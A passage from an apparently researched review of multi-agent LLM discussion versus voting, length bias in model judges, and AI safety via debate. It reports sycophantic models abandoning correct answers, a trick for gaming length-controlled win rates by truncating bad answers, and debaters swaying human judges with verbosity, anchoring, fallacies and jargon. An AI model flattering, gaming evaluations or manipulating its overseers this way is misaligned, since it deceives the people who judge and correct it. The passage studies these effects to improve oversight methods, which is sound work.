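Choi and colleagues also compared voting and discussion experimentally, using five instances of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B. The seven benchmarks, or standard question sets, covered random arithmetic, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), two professional and academic exams, everyday reasoning (HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA) and picking which text people had preferred (HH-RLHF). In the version of discussion shown here, every instance read all the others' answers for two rounds before a final vote.

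| Accuracy | Qwen: one instance | Qwen: vote | Qwen: discussion | Llama: one instance | Llama: vote | Llama: discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 73.2% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 74.4% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Formal logic | 49.0% | 54.0% | 55.6% | 37.9% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
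| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 62.7% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 67.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% | 44.4% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Average | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

On average, voting beat discussion by about three percentage points with both models, and longer discussions did worse. After five rounds, the average fell to 70.5% for Qwen and 67.6% for Llama. Voting also takes less computation, because each instance answers only once.

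However, discussion's overall deficit with Qwen comes entirely from arithmetic and grade-school mathematics. On the other five benchmarks, discussion was ahead by an average of 1.3 points with Qwen and behind by 1.4 points with Llama. Many of the individual differences are too small to mean much. Discussion's lead with Qwen on formal logic, for example, was two questions out of 126. The results are good evidence that discussion doesn't reliably beat a vote, but they don't show that voting is better on every kind of question.

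The measured benefit of discussion also depends on how a program extracts the answers. Choi and colleagues told every instance to put its final answer in a fixed format. When they instead used the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original discussion experiments on GSM8K, Qwen's score fell to 67.0% for voting and 75.3% for discussion, which put discussion ahead instead of voting. Part of the benefit in earlier studies may have come from discussion making answers easier for the program to extract.

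Choi and colleagues tested the martingale prediction by measuring the instances' average accuracy in each round. On most benchmarks it barely changed. Qwen stayed between 80.2% and 80.3% for five rounds on professional medicine, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The series also seems to start after the first exchange, since the paper numbers the initial answers as round 0. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 54.0% in round 1, far below the 81.4% it scored alone, so the largest change may have come before accuracy leveled off. The martingale is a reasonable approximation for many tasks, but it doesn't explain why some discussions make the instances less accurate.

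### How instances give up right answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) looked more closely at such losses. The researchers put GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten groups of three, some with copies of one model and some mixed. Each group discussed questions for two rounds, and they compared a vote on the first answers with a vote on the last. They used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and repeated each test five times.

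On CommonsenseQA, discussion lowered accuracy in all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, it lowered accuracy in seven groups. The largest drop was from 40.0% to 28.0%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistrals. On grade-school mathematics, discussion raised accuracy in six groups and lowered it in four. Differences of about a point are within the margin of error, but the consistent losses on CommonsenseQA are hard to attribute to chance.

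Wynn and colleagues also tracked how each instance changed its answer. Most instances that started with a wrong answer kept it. When instances changed their answers, they more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An instance was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two agreed with it.

A copy can have good reason to adopt the majority's answer. If three equally reliable copies answer independently and two agree against the third, the two are more likely to be right. But if every copy simply joined the majority, the discussion would give the same result as a vote on the first answers while using more computation. Discussion can do better than the vote only if a minority with the right answer persuades the others. It does worse when right majorities break up more often than wrong ones.

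One possible cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreement with others ahead of accuracy. It is best known from conversations with users, where training on human approval may reward agreement. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter it with a prompt that promised models a payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximise their total. The prompt did not significantly reduce the number of right answers the models abandoned, and in many cases the number rose.

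In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a disagreement fails to lead to the right answer. Their "disagreement collapse rate" is the share of questions that did not end with every instance right, among those where the instances initially disagreed and at least one was right. It includes questions where all the instances settled on a wrong answer and questions where they still disagreed after five rounds.

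| Discussion between copies | MMLU-Pro: collapse rate | CommonsenseQA: collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3-32B | 62.7% | 81.7% |
| Two Llama 3.3-70B | 62.1% | 86.4% |
| Three Qwen3-32B | 31.7% | 43.4% |
| Three Llama 3.3-70B | 36.6% | 49.4% |

When two instances disagree and one is right, choosing between them at random would fail half the time. All the pairs did worse, although they could also fail by never agreeing. The rates for groups of three are lower partly because two of the three may have been right from the start. When a judge chose between the answers of two Qwen instances on CommonsenseQA, the collapse rate fell from 81.7% to 41.3%. Some of that improvement is automatic, because a judge's verdict always ends the disagreement.

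To test whether sycophancy was responsible, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate from 0 to 100 how much each instance echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself. Across their CommonsenseQA discussions, this score had a correlation of 0.902 with the rate at which instances gave up right answers. This is weaker evidence that sycophancy was the cause than it seems, because the two measures overlap. GPT-5-mini's instructions were to look for instances that changed their response to match others, which is also how an instance usually loses a right answer in a discussion.

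Yao and colleagues tested this more directly by varying how agreeable the instances were. They wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony ahead of accuracy, and tested every pairing. Pairs of Qwen instances scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA, with the lowest score when both were peacemakers. Excessive agreeableness therefore lowers accuracy, but making the instances less agreeable raised it very little. A single Qwen instance scored 85.5% on the same questions, higher than any of the pairs.

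Choi and colleagues estimated what a discussion could achieve if it never lost a right answer. They fixed an instance's answer as soon as it was correct, which required access to the answer key. After five rounds, Qwen's average across the seven benchmarks was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting. This overstates what better discussion could achieve, because instances that were wrong kept getting new attempts until they happened to be right. Two other rules don't need the answer key. One keeps an answer that matches the majority, and the other sometimes copies the majority. These rules raised the two-round average from about 73% to 76%, which is still slightly below a simple vote, so they seem to work mainly by recovering accuracy that discussion had lost.

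Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and their tendency to give up right answers may not carry over to current ones.

### Mixing different models

If copies fail to correct each other because they make the same mistakes, different models should be better at it. Zhang and colleagues reached this conclusion after testing five discussion methods on nine benchmarks with four models. They compared the methods with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a single model is told to reason step by step. The discussion methods used about six model calls per question instead of one, but none did significantly better than chain-of-thought prompting in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Majority voting over several step-by-step answers did better still in most cases.

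Part of this gap may come from the prompts. Two of the methods, including the one from Du and colleagues, did not include an explicit instruction to reason step by step, and adding one improved their results. With GPT-4o-mini, Du and colleagues' method was worse than step-by-step prompting on six benchmarks and better on two, both in mathematics.

The five methods failed in different ways. Three of them corrected many wrong answers but also changed many right ones to wrong. The other two, including Du and colleagues' method, did less of both. Zhang and colleagues then had the program pick GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1-70B at random to write each response. With Du and colleagues' method, the mixture averaged 76.7% accuracy across the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9% for Llama alone. The mixture helped mainly on questions that only one of the two models could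 solve.

The mixture also beat step-by-step prompting, but only when Zhang and colleagues averaged that method's results over both models, which gives 72.5%. The nine step-by-step scores they report for GPT-4o-mini average 77.0%, slightly more than the mixture. Someone who knew GPT-4o-mini was the better model would have gained nothing by adding the other. The comparison also leaves out a plain vote across the two models, which would show whether they benefited from reading each other's answers.

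Differences between models help most when the models are about equally good. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time, so the best model does better alone. The best model also did better alone when Wynn and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral discuss MMLU questions. Discussion raised the group's accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% by itself.

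### When discussion can improve on a vote

Several papers from 2026 accept the martingale result but argue that it doesn't apply to every form of discussion. Each changes something that Choi and colleagues' model holds fixed.

Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that instances only count answers. In their version, an instance also examines the arguments and adds extra weight to the answer that its own critique favours. The expected change in one round is

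change in the chance of being right = δ ÷ (total weight after the round)

Here δ, the advantage of the critique, is the average weight the critique gives the right answer, minus the weight it would give if it only reflected the instance's existing belief. In the urn example, if the critique adds one ball, and that ball goes to the right answer 80% of the time, then δ is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The urn grows to 14 balls, and the chance of being right rises from 70% to 70.7%. If the advantage stays the same, five rounds raise it to 72.4%, with each round adding less than the one before. A critique that is right 70% of the time leaves the chance unchanged, and one that is right 60% of the time lowers it, even though both are better than a coin toss.

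To improve the critique, Liu and colleagues trained models on their own disagreements. The model answers a mathematics problem several times. The training program then picks two of these attempts, usually with different results, and gives them to the model, which answers again. Both the first attempts and the new answer earn a reward of +1 if correct and −1 if not. Liu and colleagues report that models trained this way did consistently better in discussions than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also became better at solving problems alone, so better critique may not explain all of the improvement.

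Zhu and colleagues instead start the discussion with more varied answers, drawing ten and choosing the five with the most variety rather than using five random ones. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Their proof that this helps assumes that a discussion is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers.

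Starting a discussion from the most varied answers can fail if the instances only count how many of them gave each answer. Suppose six of ten instances answer a question correctly and the other four are all wrong in different ways. A vote among the ten gives the right answer, but the five most varied answers include one right answer and four wrong ones. The discussion then succeeds only if the instances can critique the answers well enough to recognise the right one.

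The varied start often beat a vote among five random answers. Qwen's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 80.8% to 83.6%, and Llama's on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge rose from 83.2% to 87.7%. On the full set of MMLU questions, however, both models scored about two points lower with the varied start than with the vote. The varied start also had an advantage in the comparison because it draws twice as many answers. Without any selection, the variety of the first answers correlated only very weakly with how much discussion helped, at 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama.

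Zhu and colleagues also drop the assumption that all answers count equally. Each instance states its confidence from 0 to 10, and the others take it into account. Suppose right answers have an average confidence of 8 and wrong ones 5. If 70% of the answers are right, they carry 5.6 ÷ (5.6 + 1.5) = 79% of the total weight, so beliefs drift towards the truth. This advantage disappears if right and wrong answers have equal confidence, and beliefs drift away from the truth if instances are more confident when they are wrong.

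Models are often confident in wrong answers, so asking them to state their confidence as a number isn't enough. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward confidence that matched correctness and to teach the models to use one another's confidence. The trained models beat the vote of the untrained ones on all eight test sets with Qwen and on seven of eight with Llama. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 points, with the largest on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Llama's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 35.2%. But a version trained only to choose the best answer, without the confidence reward, reached 35.0% on GPQA from a varied start. Confidence made a clearer difference on CommonsenseQA, where it raised Qwen's accuracy from 77.6% to 82.8% with the varied start in both cases.

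*Breaking the Martingale Curse* (2026) also gives answers unequal influence, but its method, AceMAD, weights them by how well each instance predicts what the others will say. The idea is that an instance that avoids a common mistake may predict that others will make it, while instances that make the mistake predict that everyone will agree with them. For example, an instance that detects the trick in a riddle can often predict the popular wrong answer. Giving more influence to instances that predict well lets a well-informed minority outweigh the majority.

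The paper reports large improvements over other methods on difficult subsets of six benchmarks, including questions on which the initial majority was wrong. A majority vote always fails on those questions, so any method that sometimes chooses a minority answer has an advantage there. The overall value of the paper's method also depends on how often it overturns a correct majority. It still needs at least one instance to detect the mistake, which is least likely when all of them are copies of the same model.

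## Why judges favour longer arguments

A longer argument often deserves to win because it may contain a reason or evidence that the shorter one lacks. A judge's preference for the longer argument is a verbosity bias only when the extra words add neither. Longer arguments usually have more content, so researchers have to separate the effect of length from that of content to measure the bias.

### Separating length from content

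The most direct way to test for length bias is to pad an answer and see whether the judge prefers it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) took 23 chatbot answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and placed the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time.

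Padding is artificial, so other studies use unaltered model answers and check whether the judge favours length more than it should. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), Saito and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 tended to choose the longer of two answers of comparable quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter.

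Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time when the better answer is longer and 65% of the time when it is shorter, a length bias of 20 points. On a test where the better answer is longer in 80% of the pairs, this judge scores 81%, and on a balanced test it scores 75%. The bias can therefore go unnoticed on a benchmark where the better answers are mostly longer. The same paper found this problem with a related bias, a preference for the more informative answer to a question about an image even when the image contradicts it. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When it was wrong in 50% of the pairs, they did only slightly better than guessing.

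Two other methods remove the effect of length instead of only measuring it. An evaluator can compare only answers of about the same length, or use regression to estimate how much a difference in length changes the chance of winning and subtract that effect.

### Measurements of newer judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested judges on padded answers and on longer answers that really were better. For each of 50 questions in the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expanded version that added elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. A fair judge should call each of these pairs a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that never calls a tie and picks the longer answer 70% of the time scores +0.40. In each of the second test's 25 pairs,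 judges compared a full answer of about 485 words with a copy cut to about 40% of that length.

| Judge | Padded pairs, plain prompt | Padded pairs, step-by-step reasoning | Padded pairs, reasoning with a scoring guide and both orders | Cut pairs: accuracy, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
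| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

All five judges usually picked the complete answer, but a judge that favoured length alone would have done the same. Only the padded pairs can distinguish between the two explanations. With a plain prompt, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the padded answers. The other scores are less certain. With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could be due to chance. The padding also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the "expanded" version came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the original counted as the longer answer.

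Telling a judge to reason step by step did not reduce the bias. Four of the five scores moved towards the longer answer, and the fifth stayed the same. The instruction did make Claude a better judge overall, raising its agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 65.2%.

Judges that seem to prefer longer answers may partly be responding to formatting, since long answers often have headings and lists. When Soumik gave the judges the same content with and without formatting, four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human readers preferred it only 57% of the time on a sample of these pairs.

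Other recent studies have found different amounts of remaining verbosity bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all of them, which it describes as much smaller than the effects reported in 2023. It also warns against generalising, because it used one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five general-purpose model judges from 2026 and found verbosity bias in all of them, although position bias had almost disappeared. The studies used different tests, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Anyone running debates would have to test their own judge, preferably on arguments like the ones it will read.

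### What the extra words contain

Judges may reward the information in a long answer rather than the number of words. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who already knows the question. A new detail increases information mass, but a repeated sentence adds almost nothing.

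One experiment used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 wrote both sets of answers and judged them. Answers made of the same text pasted three times won less than half of their comparisons with ordinary answers, despite their length. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, although they contained a similar amount of information to the ordinary ones. By contrast, when GPT-4 was told to be detailed, its answers won 65.8% of the time, while concise answers won only 16.0%. Telling it to be detailed, relevant and logical raised the win rate to 70.2%.

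GPT-4 therefore did not favour longer answers regardless of their content. Soumik's padding elaborated on the answer, and it may have worked better because elaboration is harder to recognise as empty than a repeated paragraph. Human judges in Hu and colleagues' study also preferred the detailed answers, choosing them 61.6% of the time. They chose the concise ones only 10.8% of the time, even less often than GPT-4 did. But when the question was whether a particular tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

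To remove the advantage of length, Hu and colleagues prepared five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words, and compared every answer with the reference in its own range. With lengths matched this way, the concise answers won 28.4% of the time and the detailed ones 55.4%. Human verdicts on the same pairs were within about one percentage point of these figures. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but a reference answer that has to fill 900 words may contain padding.

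The same preference can affect training. Hu and colleagues gave concise, ordinary and detailed answers to ten reward models, which score answers to help train another model. The average scores were 1.2, 3.2 and 4.1 respectively. They also examined a common training method that teaches a model to prefer answers people chose over ones they rejected. The method raised the win rate of a 70-billion-parameter model by 8.3 points against the usual reference answers and by 7.0 points against references of matching length. Longer answers therefore accounted for some of the improvement, but not most of it.

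Information mass includes false information as well as true, and this gap in the theory matters for debate. An invented alibi with a time, a place and two witnesses may contain as much information as a real one. A judge that can't check these details may still count them in the argument's favour.

### Taking length out of a win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used regression to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, their formula is:

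log-odds that m wins = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d ÷ s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. They are 0 when both sides are equally likely to win. The three terms represent different influences on the verdict:

- **The models:** θₘ − θ_b is the general advantage of one model over the other.
- **Length:** d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function flattens out, so another 100 words matter less when the answer is already much longer. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts.
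- **The instruction:** γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how differently the two models respond to difficulty.

After estimating these numbers from the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds back into a probability for each instruction, and average the results:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

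For example, GPT-4 told to answer with as much detail as possible had a raw win rate of 64.3% against the same model without that instruction, and a length-controlled win rate of 51.6%. If all 805 instructions are treated as a single average one, the instruction term drops out. A win rate of 64.3% corresponds to log-odds of 0.588, and 51.6% to log-odds of 0.064, so the length term must be the difference, 0.524. If the detailed answers were one standard deviation longer, the length term would be φ times tanh(1), or 0.762φ, which makes φ about 0.69. Setting the length term to zero leaves the detailed version almost equal to its baseline, as expected when both are the same model.

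The correction also made the benchmark harder to manipulate. GPT-4's raw win rate varied between 22.9% and 64.3% depending on whether the prompt asked for concise or detailed answers, but its corrected rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the benchmark's correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this improvement was inconclusive (p = 0.07). Models with shorter answers gained most. Claude 3 Opus's win rate, for example, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

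A developer can still exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters and leaving its good ones alone. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would have won with longer answers. In one test, this trick raised a model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues reduced the figure to 12.2% by limiting the size of φ.

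### What the correction loses

Length is partly a consequence of quality. Including more relevant facts makes an answer longer, and the judge may prefer the answer because of those facts. If the regression attributes this preference to length, setting the length term to zero removes the credit for the facts along with the bias.

The human verdicts in Hu and colleagues' study show how large this loss can be. People preferred the answers written to be detailed, relevant and logical 66.7% of the time. GPT-4's raw win rate for these answers was close, at 70.2%, but the length-controlled win rate was 49.4%. For concise answers, the human win rate was 10.8% and the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. The correction made both estimates worse at predicting what people prefer. Some of the human preference may itself be a bias, but these instructions had no answer key that could show how much.

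*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression also needs both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model always writes long answers, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of ability. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when the instructions asked for different lengths.

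The regression, like swapping the order of the arguments, corrects an average over many comparisons and can't be used to identify which individual debate verdicts to reverse. A judge that discounted arguments for being long would also discount sound objections that need the length, such as the critic's case in the tree problem.

### Long arguments within a debate

In the studies above, judges compared whole answers. A debate judge also has to work out how the arguments relate to one another, because an argument may look strong until a later one refutes it. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether length makes this harder in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* They gave four models the arguments from 19 debates as a numbered list and asked them to rank the arguments by strength.

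The researchers compared the rankings with scores from a formal method called QuAD. Each argument starts with a score of 0.5, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower. Stronger arguments have more effect. QuAD uses a map of which arguments support or attack which others, whereas the models had to infer these relations from the text.

With a plain prompt, the correlation between the models' ranking and the formal ranking was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of the arguments, 0.26 for the next quarter, 0.11 for the third and 0.24 for the longest. The models ranked the shortest arguments most accurately, but accuracy didn't fall steadily with length. When the prompt included three worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, the correlation rose to between 0.63 and 0.69 in every quarter, and the differences between quarters almost disappeared.

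The length of the whole debate also seemed to matter. Sanayei and colleagues used the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury. With the worked examples, the correlation was 0.33 for the first act (39 arguments), 0.28 for the second (33) and 0.43 for the third (11). Three acts are too few to establish a trend, and the acts differ in more than length.

These results concern accuracy, not a preference for long arguments, since a model may misjudge a long argument by rating it too low as well as too high. The formal scores also measure how well an argument holds up within the debate, not whether it is true. The study still suggests that length could help a debater who is wrong, because a judge that can't work out which parts of a long case the opponent has refuted may rely on a general impression instead.

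### When judges debate their verdicts

If a single judge is biased, a second model might notice and object. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested this by having a judge discuss its verdict with a critic. The judge first scored two answers to a question. The critic, which was encouraged to disagree, then commented on the scores and gave its own, and the judge could revise its verdict. The judge and critic repeated this for three rounds. Unlike in judged debate, the judge also took part in the argument.

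To measure bias, Ma and colleagues reran each comparison after a change that shouldn't affect the verdict. They lengthened one answer, swapped the order of the answers, added a statement that most people preferred one of them, or told the judge to reason about the question before reading the answers. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. The table shows the results on MT-Bench when both the judge and the critic were GPT-4o-mini.

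| Change | Judge alone | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer lengthened | 71.6% | 63.7% | 59.8% |
| Order of answers swapped | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Majority opinion added | 74.6% | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| Reasoning before judging | 83.5% | 73.1% | 71.9% |

Consistency fell after the first round for all four changes, in all nine judge-critic pairings and on both question sets. Later rounds did little to restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies all four biases.

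The evidence on verbosity is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The consistency rate counts every changed verdict, including changes in favour of the shorter answer. A critic that tries to disagree may just make the judge less stable, and so more likely to change its verdict whatever the researchers alter. To tell instability from bias, researchers would have to run the same discussion twice on unaltered answers and also count how many of the changed verdicts favour the longer answer.

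Judgments were more stable without an exchange between judges. In another arrangement, one model read the independent verdicts of several judges, then chose one or wrote its own. In most cases, consistency stayed within about two percentage points of a single judge's. With larger groups, the effect of answer order shrank. For example, when GPT-4o-mini wrote a verdict after reading those of four judges, its consistency after the answers were swapped rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on the second set of questions. The effect of lengthening an answer didn't shrink reliably.

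Discussion also reduced order effects when the critic was a model the researchers had modified to ignore order. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict when the answers were swapped in 83.1% of MT-Bench comparisons, compared with 79.3% when it judged alone. A critic can therefore reduce a bias it doesn't share, but Ma and colleagues had no comparable critic for length.

### Human judges and detective stories

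The most direct evidence on debate comes from an experiment with human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had believed guilty. The judges hadn't read the story, so they depended on the debaters for the facts.

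Each debate had six turns. Both sides first described the case, then argued for the guilt of their suspect, and finally replied to each other. The researchers made one ordinary debate for each story and then changed one side's arguments in four ways:

- **Verbosity:** the side argued at greater length.
- **Anchoring:** it placed information so that an early impression would influence later judgments.
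- **Fallacies:** it used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** it used technical or legal-sounding language.

The study applied each change to the side that was right and to the side that was wrong, in two versions each, which produced 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. After exclusions, 369 people judged one debate each and received a bonus if they named the real culprit.

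If the researchers had looked only at accuracy, a manipulation that helped both sides equally could have appeared to have no effect. They therefore measured whether verdicts moved towards the manipulated side, whichever side that was:

log-odds of choosing side A = α + β × X

X is +1 if side A was manipulated, −1 if side B was, and 0 in the ordinary debates. The constant α is how much the judges leaned towards side A regardless of manipulation, and a positive β means manipulation helped the manipulated side. The researchers converted β into a shift in probability by taking half the difference between side A's chance of winning when it was manipulated and when side B was.

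Manipulating a side shifted the judges' decisions towards it by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If the judges had no lean to begin with, a side would have won 58.6% of the time when it was manipulated and 41.4% of the time when its opponent was. An effect this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002).

| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% confidence interval |
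|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect and came closest, with p = 0.052 before correcting for the four tests and 0.209 after. The differences between the four effects are well within what chance would produce, so the data don't show that verbosity is more effective than the other methods.

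The verbose arguments contained an extra supporting reason. A judge who found this reason convincing was responding to content, so the 11.1 points can't be pure verbosity bias. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the manipulation raised information mass as well as length.

The way the researchers chose the debates probably made the effect larger. They showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, not from typical ones. The result still matters for training, because a debater would also keep the tactics that won.

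The researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's turns and kept the other side's turns from the ordinary debate. The opponent's rebuttals therefore answered the original argument and couldn't point out the new fallacy or dispute the additional reason. The experiment shows that these tactics influence judges who also read an opposing case, but an opponent who could reply might have weakened the effect.

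Judges who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. Of the 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the other judges. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, the order was fixed for each story, with the true accusation first in two stories and second in the other two. The difference could arise because the two stories where it came first were easier to solve. Either way, the judges were right only about half the time overall, and people this unsure may be easier to influence than people who can check the evidence.

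### The cost of answering many claims

Length can also help a debater even when the judge has no bias towards long texts, because each additional claim gives the opponent more to answer, and refuting a claim usually takes longer than making it. Suppose each side has 150 words, and a claim takes 15 words to make and 50 to refute. One side can make ten claims, but the other can refute only three. If the judge counts the seven unanswered claims as true, the first side wins even if all ten are false.

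How much this matters depends on how the claims fit together. In a chain of reasoning, every step has to be true, so the opponent needs to refute only one. Longer chains are also less likely to hold. If each of ten steps has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. When the reasons are separate, any one of them might be enough to support the conclusion, so the opponent has to answer them all. Similarly, in the formal method that Sanayei and colleagues used, an argument that nobody attacks keeps its starting score.

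A debater who gives many reasons can lose one point and say that the others still stand. Irving and colleagues' proposal partly avoids this problem by having the debate follow a single line of argument, but only if the judge treats a refuted claim as decisive.

There is large-scale evidence that making many claims is persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*) studied nearly 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with language models. The models that changed people's minds most tended to make the most factual claims. The training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The models faced no opponent who could point out false claims, so the study doesn't show how much of the advantage of making many claims would remain in a debate.

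A word limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because it encourages debaters to use many short claims instead of a few that they explain properly. A limit on the number of claims would more directly reduce the work of replying. The rules could also require each side to name the claim its answer depends on, so that the opponent can focus on refuting it and the judge on checking it.

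## What a judge gains from an opposing argument

An opposing debater can show the judge evidence the judge could not otherwise see, point out a flaw the judge could have found but missed, or add nothing. The best-known early gains came from experiments that hid evidence from the judge, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from seeing that evidence and how much from better checking.

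### Hidden passages

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues published two of these experiments in 2022, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. People wrote the arguments and other people judged them. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

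A year later, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues got a better result with strong human debaters. The judges couldn't read the passage and saw only the arguments and the excerpts that the debaters chose to reveal. They were more accurate after these debates than after consultancy, but debate no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models again in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read the passage argued for opposite answers before a judge that had not, either a weaker model or a person. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

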